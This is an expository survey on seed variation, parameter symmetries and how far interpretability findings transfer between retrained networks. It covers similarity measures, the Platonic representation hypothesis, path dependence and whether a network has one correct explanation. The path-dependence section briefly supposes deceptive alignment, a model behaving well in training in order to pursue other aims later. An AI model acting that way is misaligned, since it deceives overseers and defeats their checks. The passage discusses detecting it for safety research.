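# Symmetry Breaking in Training and How Far Interpretability Findings Transfer Across Seeds

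## Seeds, symmetries and how two trained networks are compared

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error on example data. Two runs of the same training procedure with different random choices usually produce networks that score about equally well but have weights that look very different. Part of the difference is in labelling, because many equivalent arrangements of the weights perform the same computation and training ends in one of them. In this process, called symmetry breaking, training moves the network from a symmetric state, such as a layer of identical neurons, to one of several less symmetric states.

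The difference matters for interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. A typical study takes one trained model and finds a component, or a direction in its internal activity, that seems to do a particular job. If someone retrains the model, the component may appear in the same place or a different one, or the new model may do the job another way. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) say that researchers rarely check which of these happens. They give the example of a model trained on data about a disease, where a doctor would learn little about the disease from a mechanism found in the model if the next training run produced a different mechanism.

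### What a seed fixes

A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices. It sets the starting weights and the order of the training data, along with any random changes to training images (augmentation) and any random disabling of parts of the network during training (dropout). A retrain is a model trained again by the same recipe with a different seed. Some retrains start from scratch, while others start from a shared pretrained model and so have much of their training in common before their seeds differ.

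An experimenter can also give each source of randomness its own seed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) does this for image networks, with 4,000 runs per setting. After a single pass through the data, changing the starting weights, data order and augmentation together gave a standard deviation of 1.33% in test accuracy. Changing only one of them gave 60–75% of the variance from changing all three. These shares sum to more than 100%, so the effects of the three sources don't simply add up. One small change is enough to make a run end up in a different place, and it seems not to matter much which source the change comes from.

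Hardware can also introduce the small differences that break symmetry. Graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in parallel, in an order that varies from run to run, and each order rounds slightly differently. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured a 0.003% effect on the output of one operation. Seeds don't control this effect, and users can only switch it off, which reduced speed by about 15% in the software library Summers and Dinneen tested. The effect grows during training. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that runs with everything else held constant matched exactly on ordinary processors, while on GPUs their weights diverged within 100 steps and their final predictions differed noticeably.

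Even the random numbers may depend on the machine. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that five GPU models drew identical random numbers from the same seed for arrays of up to 40,960 entries, but at 40,961 the oldest card's numbers differed. Such hardware differences matter little when comparing retrains, which are supposed to differ, but they complicate experiments that try to hold everything fixed except one source of variation.

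### Parameter symmetries

A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same on every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write this condition as $f(g\cdot\theta, x) = f(\theta, x)$ for all $x$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $g$ is the change. A small network is enough to show the most common symmetries. Each of its hidden neurons has incoming weights $w$ and an outgoing weight $u$, and contributes $u\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$ to the output, where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function such as tanh or ReLU (which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero).

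| Symmetry | Change to the weights | Why the output stays the same | Equivalent versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuting hidden neurons | Reorder the neurons, each with its own $w$ and $u$ | A sum does not depend on the order of its terms | $m!$ for a layer of width $m$ |
| Flipping signs (tanh) | $w \to -w$, $u \to -u$ | $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$ | $2^m$ |
| Rescaling (ReLU) | $w \to \lambda w$, $u \to u/\lambda$, for $\lambda > 0$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda z) = \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ | A continuous family |
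| Changing basis inside an attention head | $W_Q \to W_Q M$, $W_K \to M^{-1}W_K$, for invertible $M$ | The attention scores depend only on the product $W_Q W_K$ | A continuous family |

Ten hidden neurons have 3,628,800 orderings, and with tanh units the sign flips bring the total to about 3.7 billion. For a layer of 512 neurons, the number of orderings alone has more than a thousand digits.

The last row of the table concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Their attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and the weights $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine how strongly each position draws on the others. Swapping whole heads within a layer is also a permutation symmetry.

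Transformers have a further symmetry that runs through the entire model. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream, a running vector $x$ to which every layer adds its output. Choose a rotation $Q$ of that vector, and change the weights to match:

$$x \to Qx, \qquad W_{\text{in}} \to W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}, \qquad W_{\text{out}} \to QW_{\text{out}}.$$

Since $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity, each layer still receives $W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}Qx = W_{\text{in}}x$, so it computes what it did before and adds a rotated version of its old output to the rotated stream. *ARO* (2026) points out that the same rotation has to apply to the input embeddings, every layer and the output head, because otherwise they would use different bases.

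Normalisation complicates this rotation symmetry. Many transformers use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its overall size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The division preserves the symmetry because rotation doesn't change a vector's size, but the gains can break it because they scale coordinates differently. Folding the gains into the next weight matrix fixes this without changing the network's function. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to move that subtraction into the neighbouring matrices too, leaving an RMSNorm without gains. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the symmetry to rotate language models so that they are easier to store at low precision.

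Zhao and colleagues report that, under known conditions, these symmetries account for every pair of tanh networks that compute the same function. ReLU networks have extra cases, called hidden symmetries. For example, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax+b)$ outputs zero everywhere if $a$ and $b are both zero, or if $a = 0$ and $b = -1$, but no rescaling turns one setting into the other. In experiments, hidden symmetries were less likely in wider networks and more likely in deeper ones.

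### A rotation can change the course of training

Two sets of weights that compute the same function may still train differently. If plain gradient descent starts from a rotated copy of the weights, it follows a rotated copy of the original path. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, does not, because it divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's own gradient size, which makes its steps depend on the choice of axes.

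If the gradient on two weights is (2, 1), Adam's first step has the same size on both, so it points at 45 degrees, while the gradient points at about 27. If we rotate the axes so that the first one lies along the gradient, the gradient becomes roughly (2.24, 0), and Adam steps straight along it. The loss and the starting function are the same, but the step is different. Reordering the axes or flipping their signs reorders or flips the step's components in the same way, so permutations remain symmetries of Adam's training as well as of the function.

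In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) tested this on pairs of small transformers that learned addition modulo 47. The models in each pair initially computed exactly the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. They trained on the same data in the same order. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, by four orders of magnitude more than a control pair whose weights differed by a perturbation of $10^{-7}$. By the end of training, their query-key products differed by 56%. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the control pairs. The models had two layers, though the divergence also appeared at the width of GPT-2 small.

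Something similar seems to happen in the residual stream. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that some of its individual coordinates have special meaning, although in principle none should, and tentatively attributed this to Adam. Consistent with this, *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trains significantly worse under Adam after a random rotation of its parameters. So if a retrained network looks like a rotated copy of the original, the symmetry explains why the copy works but not why training produced it.

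### Same weights, same function or same score

People who say two networks have "learned the same thing" may mean any of three relations, and the rest of the subject depends on distinguishing them.

The closest relation is **same weights up to symmetry**. Some combination of the symmetries above turns one network's weights into the other's, so whatever a researcher found in one has an exact counterpart in the other. Researchers look for this relation by matching, which means searching for the permutation or rotation that brings the two networks closest together. They often then check the loss barrier, which is how far the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights rises, at its most, above the average expected from the endpoints.

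A looser relation is **same function with different internals**. The networks give the same output on every input, but their hidden activity differs in ways that relabelling neurons cannot remove. For example, adding a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero changes a network's hidden activity but not its output. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) work out how much the internals can differ in networks with one hidden layer. They describe a network's internals by its representational similarity matrix, which records the inner product of the hidden activity produced by each pair of inputs. Adding, duplicating and rescaling neurons can produce networks with exactly the same function whose matrices are nearly uncorrelated. (They count all three operations as parameter symmetries, a wider use of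 the term than the table's.) The range of possible similarity scores grows with width, up to a limit that does not depend on what the network computes.

That result concerns which networks can exist, and training need not produce such extreme cases. Theiss and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the similarity matrix is unique for the version with the smallest total squared weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes training toward that version, but how strongly it does so in a real run is an empirical question.

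Last comes **same training score with different functions**. The exclusive-or task has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network with two ReLU neurons can solve it by computing

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),$$

and another by computing

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

Both networks are right on all four training inputs. At the point (0.5, 0.5), which was not in the training set, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. When Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron networks on this task from random starting weights, they found six distinct solutions. These fell into two families that compute different functions and have nearly uncorrelated internals. Some of their wider networks also computed different functions, even though their internals were highly correlated. A high similarity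 score is therefore poor evidence that two networks will behave alike on new inputs.

Random starting weights strongly influence where a training run ends up. Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, give a two-neuron example in which neurons that start identical stay identical, whatever the data. A random seed breaks this symmetry by giving the neurons different starting weights. If those weights are nearly identical, the neurons may diverge through a bifurcation, where a small change in a control quantity alters the number or stability of a system's resting states.

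### What interpretability researchers look for

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Networks often represent a feature as a direction in their activations (the numbers their parts produce while they run). A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

Researchers have several tools for finding and using features. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Its encoder computes which directions are active on a given input and how strongly, and its decoder stores the directions and adds them up. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations to change the model's behaviour. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*,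 McCann (2026) made one for sentiment by taking the difference between a model's average activations on 20 positive and 20 negative sentences.

Probes, SAE dictionaries and steering vectors are all defined in the coordinates of one model. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves the model's output unchanged, but these tools stop working. A failed transfer may therefore mean that the retrained model lacks the feature, or only that it represents the feature in another direction. The comparison measures are meant to distinguish these two cases.

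### Measures of similarity, and what each ignores

**Cosine similarity** is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, $u\cdot v / (\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$. It discards only the lengths, so a rotation between two models counts as a real difference. Because the order of neurons, heads or dictionary entries is arbitrary, researchers usually combine it with best-match pairing, in which they compare an item in one model with every candidate in the other and keep the highest score.

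Bali and colleagues apply this to attention heads. For each prompt, they take a head's attention pattern, the table of how much each position in the text draws on each other position, and compute its cosine similarity with the pattern of each head in the same layer of a retrain. They average over prompts, keep the best-matching head, and average again over all the retrains. Attention patterns need no rotation because their rows and columns are positions in the text, which mean the same thing in every model. But the best-match score rises with the number of candidate heads, even if they are unrelated, and two heads may match the same head in a retrain. Attention weights are never negative, so unrelated heads will generally score above zero.

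**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** compares whole layers and needs no pairing. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two networks on the same inputs, one row per input, with each column's mean subtracted. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it to the study of neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations, permutations and overall scale. It does not ignore the rescaling of single neurons or the presence of duplicates, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes, and both of these can leave the function untouched.

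Small samples can bias CKA upwards or downwards. When a layer has many more neurons than there are test inputs, standard CKA approaches 1 even for random, unrelated data. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a corrected formula. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) reports that a popular CKA estimator can be arbitrarily low for perfectly matching representations when the experimenter samples only some of the inputs and neurons.

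**Orthogonal Procrustes fitting** finds the rotation (or reflection) $R$ that brings one network's activations $X$ as close as possible to the other's activations $Y$, by minimising $\lVert XR - Y\rVert_F$. The remaining distance measures how much the two sets differ, ignoring rotations and permutations. Unlike CKA, the procedure also yields $R$, which a researcher can use to carry a probe or a steering vector from one model to the other. Ordinary linear regression is more lenient because it ignores any invertible linear map, and its score depends on which network is used to predict the other.

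*Measured or Real?* (2026) compares networks trained with different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Their features had an average correlation of 0.005 when compared dimension by dimension, and 0.902 after a Procrustes rotation. Linear CKA, which needs no rotation, gave 0.924. The paper fits the rotation on half of the test images and evaluates it on the other half. This is a sensible precaution because a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters and can make unrelated activations look similar when fitted to a small sample.

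The choice between such measures may matter most when comparing retrained networks. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026), CKA, Procrustes and a correlation of similarity matrices ranked 27 representations in much the same order, but much of that agreement came from the wide gap between trained models and controls. The agreement fell markedly without the controls, and comparisons between seeds normally include only trained models.

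**Explained variance** measures how well a tool works on another model. It equals 1 minus the squared error of a reconstruction divided by the squared error of always guessing the mean. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse is negative. McCann trained an SAE on one of nine seeds of Pythia-70m, an open language model with about 70 million parameters, and ran it on the activations of the others. Mean explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 after a Procrustes rotation.

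SAEs trained separately on each seed had decoder directions with an average best-match cosine of 0.91–0.93 in the middle layers, with no rotation applied. McCann concludes that high decoder cosines can hide a complete failure to transfer. That may well be right, but the cosines are hard to reconcile with McCann's finding that the rotations between seeds are indistinguishable from random ones. A random rotation in 512 dimensions should bring best-match cosines down to about 0.2. Something else must be keeping the cosines high, perhaps that the SAEs all started from the same random dictionary and moved little from it. This is a single-author preprint, and the point needs checking before anyone builds on it.

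High explained variance can also mislead. In McCann's smaller test model, which has 104,000 parameters, SAEs reached an explained variance of 0.94–0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. In Pythia-70m, the activation strengths of individual SAE features on the same text correlated at only 0.25–0.44 on average between seeds, even after the rotation had restored good reconstruction.

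## Three views of what separately trained networks share

How much differences between seeds matter for interpretability depends on what training does. One view is that the data and the task determine what a network learns, and the seed changes only the coordinates. Another is that chance events early in training determine which of several substantively different solutions develops. A third is that only coarse facts about a network recur when it is retrained with a different seed. Some researchers hold parts of more than one view.

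### Universality and convergence

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known statement of the first view in interpretability in *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called this claim universality. It was the third of three claims that they labelled speculative and compared to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

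Olah and colleagues drew their evidence from two kinds of neuron in image networks. Curve detectors respond to a curved boundary at a particular orientation. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smoothness on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues found both kinds in four architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They also saw a couple of such low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects.

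They called this evidence anecdotal and described what better evidence would require. Researchers would first have to characterise a feature well enough to tell it from others that merely correlate with it. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies fire on many of the same pictures. Researchers would then have to show that the same pattern of weights connects the features in each model.

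Olah and colleagues thought that circuits research would survive if universality were false, but would have to change. If universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could catalogue visual features once, in something like a periodic table. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a few models of particular importance to society and "hope they stop changing every year". If it is partly true, only some lessons would carry over from one model to another.

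All of these comparisons changed the architecture or the data. Retraining with a new seed changes much less, so a feature that recurs across architectures should also recur across seeds. This inference is reasonable, but it covers only the features compared, which were simple visual ones.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made a broader claim about whole representations. They argue that networks trained on different data, for different objectives and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. (The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.) They describe a network by its kernel, the inner products between the vectors it assigns to each pair of inputs. To compare two networks, they list each input's $k$ nearest neighbours in both and measure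 how much the lists overlap:

$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^{a}(i)\cap \mathcal{N}_k^{b}(i)|}{k}.$$

The average of $s_i$ over all inputs is 1 if the two networks always agree on the neighbours, and 0 if they never do.

Huh and colleagues applied this measure to 78 vision models. The models that solved more tasks in a standard benchmark resembled one another more than the weaker models did. They then compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbour lists for the captions resembled a vision model's lists for the pictures.

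Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer are good enough for many tasks than for a few. Larger models are more likely to be able to form the best representation. Deep networks also tend to find simple fits to their data, even when they are large enough to fit it in many complicated ways, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to strengthen with size.

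They also work through an idealised case in which the convergence is exact. Suppose the world is a series of separate events, and each kind of observation, such as a picture or a sentence, corresponds one-to-one with an event. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, and under mild conditions, it arrives at vectors $f(x)$ for which

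$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c,$$

where $P(x_a \mid x_b)$ is the chance of finding $x_a$ near $x_b$, and $c$ is a constant. The right-hand side depends only on how often events occur together, so a network that sees pictures and one that reads text have the same target.

The equation fixes the inner products, but these stay the same if all the vectors rotate together. In this strongest form of the convergence view, two retrains that both reached the solution, with vectors of the same length, would therefore differ only by a rotation or reflection.

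### Why data might matter more than architecture

Answering an audience question in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) argued that the data does most to determine which algorithms a model learns, provided the architecture is expressive enough and the starting weights are suitable. Hoogland said that different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations, while one architecture trained on different datasets gives completely different models.

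Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, connect this argument to singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many settings of the parameters do the same thing. A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of weights. It spreads its belief over all of them and shifts that belief as data arrives. After $n$ examples, its preference between two regions of weights depends mainly on the quantity

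$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n,$$

and the region with the lower value wins. Here $\ell$ is the average loss at the region's best point, and $\lambda$, the local learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution is. It is lower when more of the surrounding weights do almost as well.

The learner prefers a simple, slightly inaccurate solution to a complex, accurate one until $n/\log n$ exceeds the difference in $\lambda$ divided by the difference in loss. If the complex solution's loss is 0.001 lower and its $\lambda$ is 10 higher, the preference switches at about 117,000 examples.

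This calculation does not include a seed. If two copies of a solution differ only in the order of their neurons, they have the same $\ell$ and the same $\lambda$, and under the usual Gaussian starting assumptions the learner gives them equal weight. The seed would determine only which copy is learned.

However, real training is not Bayesian inference, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that it may not find the most probable weights. In one case they cite, small transformers learning linear regression first approached a simpler solution and then moved to a more complex one, as one would expect from the formula. This supports comparing training to Bayesian inference, but it doesn't show that seeds are unimportant.

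Hoogland warns in the same talk that two models can reach equal loss by different means, and that models with identical behaviour in training can diverge after deployment. *You Are What You Eat* treats this as the main reason to study what is inside models. Someone who thinks data matters more than anything else can therefore still doubt that it determines everything about a model.

### Critics of the Platonic hypothesis

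Huh and colleagues listed several limits themselves. The overlap between language and vision models rose with ability but reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences. Networks also can't converge on information that only one of them receives. For example, no caption conveys everything about a solar eclipse, and a belief in free speech is hard to draw.

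They also restrict the argument to systems that perform many tasks, because a specialised system may do well with shortcuts. Most evidence from seeds comes from small models trained on one narrow task, where the multitask argument gives the least reason to expect convergence. Disagreement among such models is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis for large ones.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that size alone can make networks look more similar. CKA's small-sample bias grows with the ratio of dimensions to test inputs, so wider networks score higher. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the highest score, which gives deeper models more chances to score well.

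To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one network's inputs so that they no longer correspond to the other's, and recompute the score many times, including the search for the best layers. They then take $\tau$, a threshold that shuffled data exceeds at most 5% of the time, as the new zero:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The language model's ability became less correlated with linear CKA (from 0.86 to 0.45) and Procrustes distance (from 0.89 to 0.39), but its correlation with neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

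Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks come to agree on which inputs are close to one another, but not on how far apart they are. They say this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it. That seems fair, since Huh and colleagues relied on neighbour overlap for their own main results, and a correlation of 0.45 is a good deal weaker than before but not zero. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds a caution about reading the result as local agreement without global agreement, because the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

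Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that Huh and colleagues looked for neighbours among only 1,024 pictures and captions. In a set that small, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. With more pictures to choose from, a vision model can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices no longer agree, though both are sensible.

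When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The scores on the larger set are still thousands of times higher than chance, so the models do share something. But ten neighbours out of 1,024 are roughly the closest 1%, so overlap on the smaller set shows little more than agreement on broad categories. Koepke and colleagues therefore think the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction was also coarse.

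Koepke and colleagues report in passing that pairs of models that worked with the same kind of input kept their level of agreement as the set grew. This may be the more important result for retrains, because two seeds of one model see the same kind of input and, normally, the same data. The case against convergence between pictures and text therefore does not apply to convergence between seeds.

Networks can also be similar for reasons other than learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, for models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The architecture alone can evidently produce a high score, and in this comparison training made the models less alike. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation depends on the test inputs as well as the model,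 and that researchers still disagree about what networks are supposed to converge to. A study of retrained networks needs untrained networks as a control, because otherwise researchers may attribute similarity that existed before training to the training data.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises a philosophical objection, arguing that correlations can't determine what a representation is about. If two things always occur together in the data, a network that responds to them could be representing either one, or "one or the other". This is the same difficulty as with fur and dogs, but applied to everything a network represents. The paper suggests a more modest reading, in which networks may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations, and the question about seeds requires only this reading.

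### Path dependence

Path dependence is how much a model's final properties depend on the course its training took. If it is high, runs with different seeds build different circuits early, and those circuits persist and shape later training.

This could happen because gradient descent strengthens a circuit only to the extent that doing so lowers the loss. Once one circuit handles part of the task, strengthening a second circuit for the same part lowers the loss very little, so a small early advantage can become permanent. The two exclusive-or networks in the previous section are an example of real alternatives, since changing either into the other would not lower the training loss.

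In the simplest of three hypothetical training runs, a network reaches the same final state whether it learns feature A or feature B first, so path dependence is low.

Now suppose that A makes it easier to learn C, that B makes it easier to learn D, and that a network can't have both C and D. Whichever of A and B comes first determines whether the network learns C or D, so path dependence is high. The network may still be able to move from C to D later, perhaps through something like grokking, in which a network suddenly does well on unseen examples long after memorising its training examples. But training may stop before that happens.

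The last case begins in the same way, with some runs learning C and others D. Then a more powerful component, E, develops in all of them and replaces both. Anyone who inspected these networks halfway through training would find a real difference between seeds, but the finished models would no longer have it. Path dependence is therefore low only if training continues long enough for E to appear.

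High path dependence is partly good news for AI safety. Suppose C is associated with accepting human correction, and D with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue other aims later. If the difference lasts, developers can check for it midway, while the model is simpler and easier to understand, and still trust the result when training ends. They can also intervene early and expect the effect to last. For example, a check that a model answers questions honestly might remain valid after the model becomes too capable for anyone to repeat the check.

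When path dependence is high, results don't carry over well from one run to another. Two laboratories could follow almost the same recipe and get models that score alike but differ in safety, so researchers could learn little about one by studying the other. High path dependence also undermines plans that rely on training to favour a particular kind of solution, such as the one with the smallest circuit. To predict the result, researchers would have to follow the order in which the network learns things, because comparing the possible end states would not be enough.

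Low path dependence reverses these advantages and disadvantages. Researchers could learn a lot about retrained versions of a model by carefully studying one finished model, and they could use a theory of which solutions training favours to predict the outcome without a step-by-step history. But a late reorganisation of the network could make the findings of an early check out of date or undo the effects of an early intervention.

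Consistency over time and consistency between runs could both be high or both be low, although the argument assumes that more of one means less of the other. Both would be high if every seed built the same early circuits and kept them, and both would be low if each run reorganised itself late and in its own way. Researchers therefore have to measure the two separately.

Retraining with new seeds also tests only part of what people mean by path dependence. A training process could reach the same result from almost every seed and still be easy to divert, for instance with an extra penalty during the first hundred steps. Whether that counts as path dependence is partly a matter of definition. Variation between seeds matters to someone who wants to know if a published circuit will appear in a retrain, while the effect of small deliberate changes matters more to someone who hopes to steer training.

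High path dependence is a hypothesis to test, and whether it holds probably varies with the task and the training method. Its supporters need to show not only that runs differ, but also that the differences persist to the end of training and that something early in each run determined them.

### Levels of description

The first two views treat "the same" as a single property. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) instead asks which parts of a finding should carry over from one model to another. Trott borrows this approach from neurophysiology, where researchers compare cells by their function, timing and connections even though the details of circuits vary from animal to animal.

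Trott proposes five axes along which components of two models can correspond. Components correspond on the **functional** axis if they do the same job, wherever they are in each model. Trott regards this as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and probably the only strict requirement.

The **positional** axis concerns which layer the component is in, either in absolute terms, such as the third layer, or relative to the model's depth, such as halfway through. A head's number within its layer doesn't count as position because it is arbitrary.

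On the **developmental** axis, two components correspond if they form at about the same point in training, for example after the model has been trained on two billion tokens (words or pieces of words). On the **relational** axis, they correspond if they interact with other components in similar ways. For example, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps predict whatever followed it. It depends on another head that attends to the previous token. A retrained network might have the same pair of heads in different places.

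Finally, the **configurational** axis concerns whether a function always occupies the same region of the weights or takes the same geometric form in the activations. This is the hardest axis to test because symmetries mean researchers have to match the networks before comparing them.

Induction heads do well on four of the five because they have the same function, develop in similar ways, work with the same kind of partner and tend to have similar relative positions. Trott suggests this is because their function concerns sequences of tokens, which the model works with directly, rather than a concept that people have brought to it, and because keeping track of earlier sequences directly helps a language model predict the next token. If this is right, researchers could predict which findings will recur before retraining anything. Trott's measurements broadly fit this account, since heads that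 attend to the previous token were more consistent across seeds in when they formed than in where they formed.

Some results about the Platonic hypothesis also suggest that networks share only part of what they learn. Koepke and colleagues found that networks agree on broad categories but not on the details. *Convergence Without Understanding* proposes that language models share an early, perception-like representation of their input but differ in how they reason about it, much as different mammals have a similar early visual cortex but different systems for acting on what they see.

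This view has a weakness too, because almost everything recurs at a coarse enough level. Nearly any competent language model will contain an attention head that attends to the previous token, so finding one in a retrained model is no surprise. For a claim about levels to be worth testing, researchers have to name the axis in advance and specify where correspondence should fail as well as where it should hold.

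Trott answers several objections, including the practical one that such claims are too hard to study because most models come without retrains or saved stages of training. Trott replies that the problem is even worse, because existing models reflect particular research and commercial interests and so aren't a representative sample of possible models. But Trott argues that a question can be hard to investigate and still be important. Researchers can already use open families such as Pythia and OLMo 2, and they don't need every kind of data for every question. For example, a study of position doesn't need saved stages of training.

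The reply is a sound justification for the research, but it doesn't fill the gap, and Trott's comparison of seeds covers models only up to 410 million parameters. Another objection is that automated tools will soon find the circuits in each new model directly, which would make generalisation unnecessary. Trott answers that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how those circuits are alike and how they differ.

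### Whether a network has one correct explanation

All three views assume that a researcher can find out what one network does and then look for it in another. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) question this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They borrow the concept of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one value for its parameters. They ask whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability allow only one explanation of a network's behaviour.

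They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough to search exhaustively in ways that are impossible in a large model. Exclusive-or can be built from simpler logical operations in many ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". An explanation has to include both the algorithm the network uses and where in the network each step takes place.

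Méloux and colleagues tested two common strategies. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They tried every possible subnetwork, removing the rest, and found 85 that still computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations, and found 535.8 labellings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

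The second strategy is to start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. Researchers replace an intermediate value in the algorithm with the value it would have for another input, make the corresponding change in the network's activations, and check whether the two outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas for exclusive-or and tested two algorithms by hand. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

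As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpretation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% had exactly one under the second. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

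If two teams explain a model and its retrain differently, the two networks may still be identical, since a single network can support both explanations. Matching explanations don't establish that the networks are alike either, because a search method may always favour the same kind of explanation. Researchers can control for this by analysing one network several times, with different but reasonable choices of method, and measuring how much the explanations vary before comparing seeds. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts Méloux and colleagues' premise and warns that freedom in the analysis can easily make an explanation look stable.

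Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies, including the pragmatic one that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and lets people change it. This is enough for many purposes, but it is less reassuring when two explanations make the same predictions on every test so far and different ones about a new situation, which is the case that matters most for safety.

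Another reply is to set stricter standards for explanations. Choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and it seems odd to reject a quite different account because it needs one more neuron. Méloux and colleagues think it more promising to require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving out any component. They also recommend testing explanations in several independent ways.

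Perhaps no standard will be strict enough to single out one explanation of a network, and interpretability will have to accept several that make the same predictions. Physicists can similarly describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but agree in their predictions.

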